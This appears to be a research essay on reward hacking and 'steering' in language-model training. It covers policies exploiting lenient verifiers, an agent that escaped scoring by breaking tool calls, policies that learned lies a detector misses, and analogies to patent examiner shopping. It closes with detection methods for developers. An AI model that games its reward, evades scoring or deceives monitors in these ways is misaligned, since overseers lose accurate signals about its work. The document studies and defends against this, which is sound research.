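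In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used the same fine-tuned verifier as the only judge. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced brackets or gibberish, so they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with 14 known tricks, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct. When they trained the policy on hard problems, one of the tricks spread in all three runs with this verifier and in one of three runs with the off-the-shelf version. There was no second evaluator to reach, so a policy can exploit its judge without a router.

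Lyu and colleagues' measurements also help explain why the fine-tuned verifier failed when the original did not. In tests by Huang and colleagues, single-symbol answers fooled the fine-tuned verifier 29.5% of the time and the original 23.6%. This difference is modest, but it is an average over many symbols, which hid the effect of the most successful one. When Lyu and colleagues tested the opening bracket by itself, the fine-tuned verifier accepted it on 63% of problems and the original on 13%.

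One study predicted which trick a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it, a product it called exposure. A trick spread in 12 of the study's 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were right in only six of those 12. A trick that the judge accepts more often than the first one can still take over later if the policy keeps producing it.

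Some verifiers showed no sign of being exploited in Huang and colleagues' runs. With xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout. General-verifier showed no sign of exploitation either, although it accepted 18% of gibberish answers in a separate test. A run without exploitation therefore doesn't prove that a verifier is safe, because the policy may not have produced the kinds of answers the verifier wrongly accepts.

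The same process appears on open-ended questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the stronger panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited. The share rose from 63% to 75% on science questions, and it also rose on the medical questions described earlier. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better training judge, the share showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% on medical questions and 19% and 28% on science questions.

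GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They passed multi-part criteria when the answer met only some of the parts, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, and accepted a related idea in place of the required one. On HealthBench, an outside medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

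In these runs, policies learned to exploit a judge's leniency, but each run had only one training judge, so the policy could not choose between judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also trains with one judge and uses a second, stronger judge only for measurement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to study how easily a policy finds and exploits them, not whether it can choose its judge.

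A stricter judge doesn't help if the criteria are at fault. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more false claims. Comparing judges that all use the same criteria might not reveal this problem, because there may be no leniency gap between them.

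### Avoiding a score altogether

Composer's invalid tool calls, which Cursor at first discarded and later counted as failures, are closer to steering. Discarding an output has the same effect as sending it to a judge who gives every output a neutral mark without reading it. Such a judge overlooks every fault, so escaping evaluation is the limiting case of steering toward a lenient judge. This isn't exploitation, because no evaluator has to make a mistake about the output.

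Suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of +1 and a failed one gets −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 10% of the time, a valid attempt averages −0.8 and a broken call gets 0, so breaking the call raises the expected reward. On a task where it succeeds 90% of the time, a valid attempt averages +0.8, so breaking the call lowers it. This matches Jackson and colleagues' report that the behaviour appeared where failure was likely.

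The trainer never directly reinforces a discarded example, but the example becomes more likely because the update makes failed attempts less likely and probabilities must sum to one. The effect depends on what the trainer subtracts from the scores. If it subtracted the average score of several valid attempts at the same task from each attempt's score, the resulting advantages would sum to zero and broken calls would gain no probability on average. This is hard to do in live use, where a user normally reacts to a single answer.

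Composer also learned to avoid being scored on risky edits by asking clarifying questions instead. Part of its reward came from the edits it made to users' code, and a question contains no code to penalise. Cursor couldn't penalise every question, since some requests are ambiguous. But nothing in the reward penalised excessive questioning, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. This case is on the border between the two categories. Composer steered away from an evaluator if the edit score counts as a separate one, but if the whole reward counts as one evaluator, it exploited a gap in the formula.

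Jackson and colleagues describe both episodes in a company blog post. They report no comparison run and don't say how often broken calls occurred before or after the fix. Their explanation fits the reward rule well, and the behaviour arose in a commercial product, not in an experiment designed to produce it.

Answers cut off by a length limit raise a similar issue. Trainers cap the length of an output, and some exclude unfinished answers that reach the cap from the update. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, outputs grew towards the cap faster when the trainer excluded more of these truncated answers, and excluding 30% of them produced growth comparable to excluding them all. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, also found that excluding truncated answers led to longer responses when the cap was 20,000 tokens, though it improved accuracy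 on tasks needing short or medium-length reasoning.

Longer outputs are consistent with the policy escaping evaluation, but they also have an innocent explanation. Counting truncated answers as failures discourages length in general, so removing that penalty also allows long answers that finish in time. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which about 40% of answers hit the length cap at the start. Its developers tried several ways of excluding these answers and found that counting them as failures used fewer tokens without limiting later improvement. Cursor also settled on counting broken calls as failures.

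### Learners that change their users

The idea that a learner might improve its score by changing who it faces predates these systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a news recommender that earns credit for predicting what its users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

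They distinguished between an incentive that exists and one that a particular training method acts on, and built two small tests to tell them apart. In one, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent is its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, so persistent cooperation means that the training method has acted on the delayed benefit.

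Ordinary training passed the tests, but population-based training often failed them. This method trains many copies of a program at once, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learns only from its immediate reward, but a copy that happens to cooperate collects the benefits of its earlier cooperation, so it scores well and gets copied. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without a population, because the program's last move tended to match its current one. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

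They then simulated the recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training learned faster and predicted clicks more accurately, but they also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones caused less change with population-based training than without it.

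This is a slow form of steering, because the users' clicks are the score and the recommender changed which users were clicking. The simulation was built so that recommendations would change the audience, so the finding is that the training method increased the change. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each program's behaviour would go to another. Rotation largely worked in the small tests but failed in the recommender.

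Everitt and colleagues later added a general way to tell from a diagram whether such an incentive can exist. The 2020 experiments show whether a given training method will produce a model that acts on it. A single update may not reward a model for attracting easier users, as with the slow paths described earlier, but selection between versions can. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version gets better reactions from its current users selects in a similar way, even if each version trains only on immediate feedback.

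### A detector that chooses the labeller

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct experiment on steering. It studies a way to save money on human labelling. A lie detector examines each response and sends suspicious ones to an expensive labeller who prefers the truth. The rest go to a cheap labeller who prefers undetected lies. The response therefore determines which labeller scores it, and the labellers differ in leniency.

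Their dataset has about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful response and one that contradicts the facts in the prompt. The detector reads the internal activations of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B in most runs. They simulated the labellers with fixed scores: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. They used these scores to generate a preference between each pair of responses. They then either trained the policy on these preferences with direct preference optimisation, or trained a reward model on them and used it to score responses the policy wrote.

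If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. The truth earns 1, so the average lie earns more than the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. In one run it caught 57%, so a policy that told lies like those in the dataset would have earned an average of 0.29 per lie, less than it would have earned by being honest. Yet 93% of the trained policy's responses were lies. Almost all of them scored below the detector's threshold, so the policy had learned to produce the kind of lie that would go to the cheap labeller.

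This is the best evidence so far that training can produce steering. It also involves exploitation, because the route is rewarded only if the cheap labeller wrongly prefers lies.

Cundy and Gleave found three things that reduced the problem:

- **A more accurate detector.** When it caught less than about 70% of lies, policies that wrote their own responses lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught 95%, one such policy lied 8% of the time.
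- **Less exploration.** Policies trained by direct preference optimisation lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. They learned only from stored pairs, so they couldn't try out new wordings and see which scored well.
- **A stronger drift penalty.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a penalty below β = 0.05 led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses. As β increased, lying fell towards zero.

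One gap in the experiment is that the policy's own responses never went to a labeller during training. The detector routed only the stored responses, and the policy then learned from a reward model that imitated the resulting labels, so it learned to steer the routing only indirectly. Cundy and Gleave later checked the policy's responses against the real detector, and the responses got past it, which makes it unlikely that the policy had merely found an unrelated flaw in the reward model.

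A comparison run with the labeller chosen at random is also missing. If a random draw sent 57% of responses to the expensive labeller, every lie would earn 0.29 on average, regardless of wording, and honesty should earn more. If a policy lied under the detector but not under this draw, the difference would isolate the effect of steering. The draw would cost more than the detector, which sent only about 29% of all responses to the expensive labeller because half of the stored responses were truthful and it rarely flagged those. A draw at that lower rate would leave the average lie earning about 1.1, so lying would earn more than honesty even without steering.

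The follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to models of up to 405 billion parameters and held the policy's drift from its starting point fixed. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Larger models' reward models were better at reproducing the cheap labeller's preference for lies, but this was offset because the larger models started out more honest.

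Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version that gave every flagged response a negative score and used no expensive labeller. It worked about as well when the detector was sensitive, so the system didn't need a strict second judge if it penalised every flagged response. False alarms were the weak point. When the fine-tuning data consisted of an eight-billion-parameter model's own responses, a detector trained on other models' text and set to catch most lies flagged more than half of the truthful responses.

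The paper notes that the set-up is unrealistic in two ways. It sends the two responses in a pair to separate labellers, where normally one person would compare both, and every pair contains one truth and one lie. The use of separate labellers matters more for steering, because having one labeller judge both responses would limit steering in the same way as in BayesianRouter.

### Reasons for doubt

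A developer could reasonably conclude from this evidence that steering isn't worth much attention, because no run found so far isolates it. The fallback study shows exploitation, the Composer account has no comparison run, the recommender is a simulation, and the lie-detector experiments use invented labellers and an intermediate reward model. Nobody appears to have trained a language model under two real judges, with a router that reads the output, and compared the result with random assignment.

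Many systems, such as *Olmo 3*, also leave no room for it within a single response, because the prompt alone determines the evaluator.

Even when a policy could learn to steer which evaluator judges it, it may learn to exploit a judge's errors first. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the dominant trick appeared in most of the outputs and displaced the others. A bracket that passes 63% of the time is worth far more than a style that raises the chance of passing by 25 percentage points. A policy that can reach an easily fooled judge may therefore settle on exploiting that judge's worst error and never develop a subtler habit. By that reasoning, a developer should spend money on better judges before working on routers.

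The last objection is that training can't reinforce what the policy never writes. Before Lyu and colleagues planted their tricks, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them, and none spread in the three runs trained without planting. In the runs where a trick did spread, it had first received between 234 and 804 rewards. With their 256 responses per step, a steering style that appears in 0.1% of outputs and raises the chance of a pass by 0.25 would receive about 0.06 extra rewards per step. At that rate, it would take more than 3,600 steps to reach even 234, and their runs lasted 300. This is a rough calculation, since the rate would rise as the style spread, but it suggests that training could easily fail to reinforce a rare style.

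Longer runs weaken this objection. The policy in the fallback study found the bracket without planting. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses per batch. If each iteration used one batch, the policy had generated about 3.7 million responses by iteration 450, compared with 76,800 in each of the unplanted runs. It was also a larger model of a different kind, so sample size may not fully explain the different result.

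The doubts about exploration are much stronger for a router that responds to an unusual phrase than for one that responds to length, a parsing error or a rejection. A style that starts at 20% of outputs, with the same advantage of 0.25, would earn 234 extra rewards in about 18 steps. A particular length or format can easily be that common, and so can failure. In the Skywork run, 40% of answers were hitting the length cap before training had changed the model.

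## How patent applicants and paper authors reach a chosen examiner

The wording of a patent application has long affected which examiner judges it, and some examiners grant far more patents than others. Authors at large machine-learning conferences are in a similar position, because software chooses their reviewers partly based on the abstract.

### How the patent office chooses an examiner

A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define what the patent would cover. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) groups its examiners into art units by field of technology. Righi and Simcoe, economists at Boston University, describe the assignment as a two-step match, first to an art unit and then to one of its examiners. Traditionally, a supervisor chose the examiner. Lemley and Sampat (2009) interviewed supervisors for *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant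 Rate* and found that they based this choice mainly on workflow and familiarity with the technology, not on the quality of the application.

USPTO's *909 Routing and Docketing of Applications*, part of the office's manual for examiners, describes the current procedure. Each ordinary application receives symbols from a catalogue of technologies, and a mark called the C-star identifies the symbols that represent what the applicant claims. An automated system compares the symbols with the fields each examiner covers, and also accounts for the examiner's workload and the backlog in the field. In the diagram test, there is therefore a path from the claims to the symbols, then to the examiner, and then to the decision.

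This router makes many mistakes. Outside contractors assign the symbols, and the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification and Routing* (2023) found that the two contractors' error rates averaged 19% and 27% between March 2021 and December 2022, although their contracts allowed at most 10%. It also reports that the USPTO introduced automated routing in October 2020 and paused it in August 2022, after examiners complained of receiving applications they weren't qualified to judge. The manual now presents automated routing as the normal procedure. These errors make steering less reliable, but an applicant can still gain by improving the odds of a favourable assignment.

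Examiners can challenge a symbol they think is wrong, and a successful challenge may send the application to someone else. A developer could likewise let a judge return any output that falls outside its subject. That would catch crude misrouting, but it would also give the output another way to affect which evaluator judges it, since a policy could learn to write answers that the strict judge returns. Repeated patent challenges can also be slow. In 17 applications with more than four challenges each, the auditors found an average of 399 days between the end of the first challenge and the end of the last.

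### How much the examiner matters

Mehrle's *Forum Shopping Within the United States Patent and Trademark Office* reports that in 2016 an application in art unit 3628 was five times as likely to become a patent as one in unit 3689, although both units handled business processing and pricing. In another pair with the same official description, one unit granted 29.8% of applications and the other about 81%.

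Mehrle traces much of the difference to the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, which held that an automated way of reducing risk in financial transactions was an abstract idea and so not patentable. Examiners of business methods applied the decision far more often than other examiners did. In the finance group, grants fell from 25% of examiners' actions to about 2.6%. The difference has lasted. *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO*, by the patent-analytics company Juristat, reports a rejection rate of about 79% in finance unit 3690 in early 2026, after a long period between 82% and 87%.

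A difference in grant rates between two units doesn't prove that one is more lenient, because units with the same description may still receive different inventions. Lemley and Sampat reduced this problem by comparing examiners within the same unit. They followed 9,960 applications filed in January 2001, of which 70.5% had become patents by June 2008. The grant rate was 11.3 percentage points higher for the most experienced examiners than for the newest. It was about 8 to 11 points lower for examiners who searched earlier patents and publications most thoroughly than for those who searched least. Lemley and Sampat found little sign that supervisors were giving the stronger applications to the more generous examiners.

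They also checked 2,761 applications that companies had filed at both the American and European patent offices. Experienced American examiners were more likely than new ones to grant applications that the European office had rejected, but experience made no significant difference for those it had granted. Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat the European decision as correct. If it is even a rough guide to quality, though, the gap between examiners was concentrated in weak applications, much as the lenient judge in the earlier example passed more wrong answers but no more right ones. Applicants with the least deserving inventions would then gain the most from choosing an examiner.

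Some examiners differ from their colleagues by much more than 11 points. *Why Your Patent Examiner Has No Reason to Allow*, an article from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, cites a study of 24 examiners who allowed an average of 6.4% of applications, while others in the same art units allowed more than 52%.

### From Bell's telegraph to targeted drafting

Crouch's *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* traces the drafting of applications to suit an examiner back to Alexander Graham Bell. On 14 February 1876, Bell applied for the patent that came to cover the telephone, under the title "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government alleged, in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1888, that Bell had "purposely framed his said application and claim in ambiguous and general terms". According to the government, the examiner didn't realise that Bell was claiming the transmission of speech, and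 so never searched for earlier work on it. Bell received the patent three weeks after applying, and it survived the litigation.

The government's charge was about what the examiner failed to look for, not which examiner received the application. If the charge was true, Bell was exploiting an evaluator rather than steering the application to one. Modern drafters can do both at once by presenting an application as something else, because it may then also reach an examiner who knows the real field less well. Righi and Simcoe found that more specialised examiners grant fewer applications and narrow the claims more before granting them, so an evaluator can be lenient simply because the work lies outside its expertise.

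Patent lawyers now have a name, targeted drafting, for wording an application so that the patent office sends it to a favourable art unit. Several companies sell software for this. Patent Bots' *Where would you rather be?* advertises a neural network, trained on the office's public records, that predicts the most likely art units for a set of claims and shows which words led to the prediction. The user can then change the claims and run the prediction again. The advertisement contrasts a unit that grants 5% of applications with one that grants 79%. In May 2026, Patent Bots (2026) added a summary of the prediction to its Microsoft Word proofreading tool because drafters tended to forget to check it.

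In IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair*, a practitioner tried a similar tool on claims for charging an electric car. The tool placed a short claim covering the charging method in a unit with a predicted allowance rate of about 81%. When the practitioner added a step that billed the user for the power, the tool placed the claim in a business-method unit, where rates were far lower. The extra step narrowed the claim, which normally makes it easier to distinguish from earlier inventions. However, the change wasn't entirely neutral, because payment does matter to patentability after *Alice*. These results were also the software's predictions, not decisions by the patent office.

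Vendors were still selling such tools in 2026, although an examiner who commented on that article in 2020 expected the coming switch to automated routing to make them useless. Juristat (2026) announced in September that the accuracy of its predictions had risen from 66.3% to 77.4%, and that lawyers could now get predictions while drafting with a language model. The company's sample request is "revise claim 1 to avoid a 3600 art unit and re-run it".

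A language model that follows this request rewrites text until an imitation of the router gives the desired result. Training could produce a similar search without anyone requesting it, and the policy would keep using the wording that worked. The vendors' figures measure how well the tools predict an art unit, not how many more patents users obtain. Measuring that would require comparing reworded applications with similar ones that nobody had reworded.

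### Choosing when to disclose

Applicants can also influence the choice of examiner without changing the invention or the claims. American law requires them to disclose any earlier patents they know of that bear on whether their invention is patentable. They can send a first list before the office has chosen an examiner and add to it later. Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner‐shopping?*, argue that the patents a firm cites influence which examiner it gets, and that firms take advantage of this.

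Barber and Diestre studied 9,763 patent applications from 2000 to 2006. Firms were more likely to cite a patent in their first list of references if a lenient examiner had handled it. They tended to hold back patents handled by tough examiners until the patent office had assigned an examiner to their application. Barber and Diestre call this examiner-shopping.

A firm that does this can disclose the same patents as one that doesn't, only in a different order. The practice is therefore a clearer case of steering than rewording a claim, which may also change what the patent covers.

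The practice was concentrated among firms developing technologies of high strategic importance in patent thickets, which are fields crowded with other companies' overlapping patents. These firms had the most to gain, but even they did it mainly where lawsuits were rare. Lenient examiners usually grant weaker patents, which competitors are more likely to challenge and courts are more likely to strike down, so an easy grant may be worth little where litigation is common. Barber and Diestre warn that fields with few challenges tend to fill up with weak patents.

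A firm's patent may be judged more strictly after it is granted, and that prospect seems to discourage the firm from steering its application to a chosen examiner, even though the rule for choosing examiners stays the same. A policy in training faces no such risk unless the developer builds it in. Once an output is scored and the update is finished, finding out later that the output was poor doesn't take back the reward.

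### When steering looks like good drafting

Monte Falcoff and Ravi Sinha, patent attorneys at Harness IP (2017), said they had seen no significant increase in art-unit shopping after *Alice*. Lawyers had long used it to reach examiners with shorter backlogs or a friendlier record. They might, for example, put hardware claims before software claims so that a hardware unit would get the application. Falcoff thought that covering the client's actual product should come first. Sinha, a former examiner, pointed out that examiners can pass on applications that fall too far outside their field.

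The IPWatchdog article drew similar doubts. One commenter said that none of the other chemistry and biotechnology practitioners they had talked to had noticed large differences between art units, but found the problem credible for software. This fits the requirement for a leniency gap.

Another commenter, Mark Nowotarski, defended the practice. He often drafts with a particular class in mind and thinks examiners appreciate it, because the application is clearly about something they know well. On this view, the drafter helps route the application to the right examiner. But wording chosen to reach the right expert can look the same as wording chosen to reach an easy examiner, and a drafter may well want both.

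For design and plant patents, which the patent office still assigns by an older procedure, it tells staff in its manual to generally take the claims as written. It warns that trying to identify the "real invention" would probably introduce more errors than it corrected.

The same difficulty would arise in training. Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a home, and the policy includes a short calculation in its answer. The calculation may help the user, but it may also lead a router to treat the answer as mathematics and send it to a judge that gives higher scores. Nobody could tell from that one answer whether the policy learned to include the calculation because of the first effect, the second, or both.

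Barber and Diestre's study suggests that a pattern across thousands of applications can be evidence of steering even when no individual application is. Any single late citation could be innocent, because the firm may not have found the earlier patent in time. But innocent delays don't obviously explain why firms would cite patents handled by tough examiners late more often than patents handled by lenient ones.

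### Matching papers to reviewers

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, receives too many papers for its organisers to choose every reviewer by hand, so software estimates how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper. Usually, a language model called SPECTER converts the paper's title and abstract, and those of the reviewer's earlier papers, into embeddings. The software measures how close the embeddings are, then looks for the assignment with the highest similarity that keeps within reviewers' workload limits and avoids conflicts of interest.

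Some researchers form collusion rings, in which they try to review one another's papers and recommend them regardless of quality. Organisers had mostly worried that these rings would exploit bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. The computer-vision conference CVPR and the language-research venue ACL Rolling Review therefore abolished bidding, which gave text matching more influence over which reviewers are assigned to each paper.

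Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, tested whether text matching was any safer. From 3,218 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023 and 7,900 reviewers, they picked pairs in which the reviewer ranked 101st in similarity to the paper. Such a reviewer would almost never get the paper normally, because the conference platform sets similarity to zero below the hundredth place. The researchers then acted as both colluders, rewording the author's abstract without making false scientific statements and choosing which of the reviewer's earlier papers to list.

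In 25 cases where a person supervised the rewording, the chosen reviewer reached the top five 92% of the time and first place 76% of the time. In 300 fully automated cases, the chosen reviewer reached the top five 93% of the time. Even reviewers who started in 1,001st place reached the top five in 67% of cases. Most papers have three to six reviewers, so a reviewer in the top five has a good chance of being assigned, though workloads and other constraints can still prevent it.

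For a comparison with training, it matters how much the author can do alone. A policy can change its output, but it normally has no accomplice who can change the evaluator's profile. Hsieh and colleagues also tested the two colluders separately, starting again from 101st place:

| Who acts | Cases in which the reviewer reaches the top five |
|---|---|
| Reviewer only, by choosing which papers to list | 41% |
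| Author only, when the software averages similarity over the reviewer's papers | 32% |
| Author only, when the software uses the most similar paper | 49% |
| Both | 93% |

The author-only figures are the closer parallel. They are much lower than the headline result, but just rewording an abstract still moved a reviewer past about a hundred others in a third to a half of cases.

### Whether readers noticed

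Hsieh and colleagues then asked 58 people with reviewing experience to skim papers for about ten minutes each, without telling them the purpose, and collected 116 short reviews. Some papers had manipulated abstracts, and in the others a language model had only paraphrased the abstract. Readers judged the abstract inconsistent with the paper in 24.2% of reviews of manipulated papers and 6.3% of the other reviews. They also judged the abstract incoherent in 25.8% of reviews of manipulated papers and 14.6% of the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

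None of the readers suspected an attempt to influence the assignment. They hadn't been told to look for one, but most real reviewers aren't either. Manipulation was probably easier to notice in the test than it would be in practice, because no person had checked the altered abstracts and they contained more changes than those in the main experiment.

A complaint about inconsistency is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. Suppose that one paper in a hundred has a manipulated abstract and that readers complain at the rates in the experiment. Among 10,000 papers, they would complain about 24 manipulated ones and 624 honest ones, so fewer than 4% of the complaints would concern manipulated papers. An accused author would also have what Hsieh and colleagues call plausible deniability, because careless writing, unfamiliarity with English or a language model's editing could explain the inconsistency.

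A developer who reads a policy's outputs one at a time faces the same odds. A rise in strange or inconsistent passages from 6% to 24% would be obvious over a thousand outputs, but any single passage could still have an ordinary cause.

### What organisers changed

Hsieh and colleagues reported the weakness to the conference platform, which introduced safeguards that a major conference has since used. The researchers recommend making reviewers list more papers, warning reviewers about manipulation and adding some randomness to the assignment. They also suggest averaging similarity over a reviewer's papers instead of using the closest one.

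Most of these measures have drawbacks for honest participants. Reviewers who have changed fields want to list only their recent work, and organisers generally prefer the closest-paper method because it gives more accurate matches when nobody is cheating. As a compromise, Hsieh and colleagues propose using the 75th percentile of a reviewer's similarity scores, so that one unusually close paper has less influence. BayesianRouter has a similar trade-off between accuracy and resistance to steering.

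### How far this carries over to training

The patent and reviewer cases suggest that a router that reads content can respond to changes that have little to do with quality. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that four widely used classifiers that route queries between language models can also be steered. A developer therefore can't assume that an output must change substantially, or get noticeably worse, before it reaches another evaluator.

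However, the people in these cases knew a good deal about the router. SPECTER is public, so colluding authors can measure each draft's effect before submitting it. They don't know the current year's reviewers, but Hsieh and colleagues found that results on the previous year's pool were a good guide. Patent drafters have commercial predictors and published grant rates. Both groups can learn where a document is likely to go before anyone judges it.

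A patent drafter can delete the billing step and immediately see the predicted art unit change, but a policy usually learns about the router only through its reward, which mixes the evaluator's effect with the quality of the work. In the earlier two-judge example, about three in ten wrong answers sent to the lenient judge would pass, compared with none or one in ten sent to the strict judge. Detecting that difference would take many samples, even for wording the policy already used.

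On the other hand, the policy gets far more attempts. A patent application takes three or four years on average, while a training run can score thousands of outputs in a single step. Training can also reinforce a wording without any theory of why it works, so the policy may pick up features that no drafter would think of trying. And if the prompt or the training data describes the routing rule, the policy may produce the relevant wording much more often from the start.

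## Detecting steering during training

Steering is much easier to measure in training than in patent examination, as long as the developer starts keeping the right records before the run begins. The developer can have every evaluator score the same output. Two patent examiners rarely decide the same application, so nobody can see how a reworded application would have fared with another examiner.

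### What to record

For every output, the log should contain the evaluator, the score and whatever the router used to choose that evaluator. A keyword rule uses the text, while the inputs for escalation include the initial reward model's uncertainty. The developer can then rerun the router on a stored output or an edited copy. The log should also record the router and evaluator versions, because a learning router or an upgraded judge can change the logged results even when the policy stays the same.

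The log should also include outputs that received no score. If Cursor had logged only scored examples, Composer's broken tool calls would not have appeared in the log. The simplest way to include unscored outputs is to treat "unscored" as another evaluator.

The next step is to plot each evaluator's share of outputs, separately for each type of prompt. In the earlier example with a strict and a lenient judge, steering raises the lenient judge's share from 20% to 60%. A jump like that is worth investigating, but a constant share doesn't rule out steering. Suppose the policy sends 40% of its wrong answers to the lenient judge and none of its right ones. The lenient judge's share is still 20%, but the average reward rises from 0.525 to 0.55.

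### Why each judge's average misleads

A developer would also plot the average score from each judge. In the example, the policy learns to send every wrong answer to the lenient judge, which passes 30% of them, while the strict judge would pass 5%.

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient judge's share of outputs | 20% | 60% |
| Lenient judge's average score | 0.625 | 0.408 |
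| Strict judge's average score | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Average reward | 0.525 | 0.625 |

The strict judge's average nearly doubles because it now receives only right answers, while the lenient judge's average falls because it receives all the wrong ones. On a dashboard, this change looks like the policy has learned to meet the stricter standard.

A standard calculation makes the mistake look more rigorous. Economists often split the difference between two groups' average wages into a part due to the groups' make-up and a part due to pay within each category. Applied to judges, the method multiplies each change in share by the judge's average score over the two periods, and each change in score by the judge's average share:

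Change in shares: 0.4 × 0.517 − 0.4 × 0.725 = −0.083

Change in scores: 0.4 × (−0.217) + 0.6 × 0.45 = +0.183

The parts add up to the true rise of 0.10, but the calculation attributes a fall of 0.083 to sending more outputs to the lenient judge and a rise of 0.183 to better work, even though the work did not improve. The method assumes that each judge receives similar work in both periods, and steering breaks that assumption. Statisticians call this problem selection bias.

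Both judges' averages can even rise together. Suppose there are equal numbers of good, middling and bad answers. The strict judge gives the good ones 0.9 and the middling ones 0.5, and the lenient judge gives the bad ones 0.3. If the middling answers move to the lenient judge, who gives them 0.6, the strict average rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and the lenient average from 0.3 to 0.45. The overall average rises by only 0.03, entirely because the lenient judge scores the middling answers 0.1 higher than the strict judge did.

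### Shadow scoring and the steering gain

Shadow scoring avoids this problem by having every evaluator score the same random sample of outputs. The extra scores are used only for measurement, not training. In the two-judge example, the lenient judge's average over the whole sample is 0.625 and the strict judge's is 0.50, both before and after steering, so the developer can see that the work hasn't improved.

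The same scores give the steering gain, which is the average reward under the real router minus the average that the same outputs would get if the developer assigned evaluators without regard to the output, in the shares used before training:

G = average of [r − Σₖ sₖrₖ]

Here r is the score the output received, rₖ is the score from evaluator k, and sₖ is that evaluator's share before training. With the original shares, the steered outputs would average 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.525. They actually average 0.625, so the steering gain is 0.10.

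If the developer sent a random 60% of outputs to the lenient judge, the average would be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.575. Using the lenient judge more often therefore accounts for 0.05 of the gain (from 0.525 to 0.575). The other 0.05 comes from sending that judge the worst outputs (from 0.575 to 0.625).

The change in average reward over a run equals the change in the fixed-share average plus the change in the steering gain, so average reward can rise while the policy gets worse. Suppose the steering style also makes the policy less accurate, so that only 45% of its answers are right. The fixed-share average then falls from 0.525 to 0.483, but adding the steering gain of 0.11 gives an average reward of 0.593, which is still higher than at the start.

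The gain needn't start at zero. Some routers send weak outputs to a lenient evaluator from the beginning, and a fallback does so by design. With these two judges, a fallback would have a gain of about 0.10 before any training. The developer should therefore measure the gain before training and track how it changes.

Published experiments already use parts of this method. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three strong judges from different companies scored the policy's answers to 300 fixed test prompts in each subject every 25 training iterations, without affecting training. The analysis covers the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, because these reflect what training is currently teaching. A developer with a router could adapt this by finding the prompts whose outputs now go to a different evaluator than at the last check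 and having the old evaluator score the new outputs as well. Arunkumar and colleagues had an exact verifier score every training output, which is practical when the verifier is a program that needs little compute.

One reference judge is not enough to identify steering. *Rubric Dropout* compares a training judge with a stronger judge every 20 steps, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't make their curves diverge, because it shifts the whole curve by a constant. That holds when one judge gives all the training scores, but under a router the curves can diverge even if every judge's bias is fixed, because outputs can move between judges. In the two-judge example, the reward climbs from 0.525 to 0.625 while the strict judge's average over all outputs stays at 0.50. The developer needs shadow scores from every evaluator to tell whether such a divergence comes from steering or from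 exploiting.

### How many outputs to score

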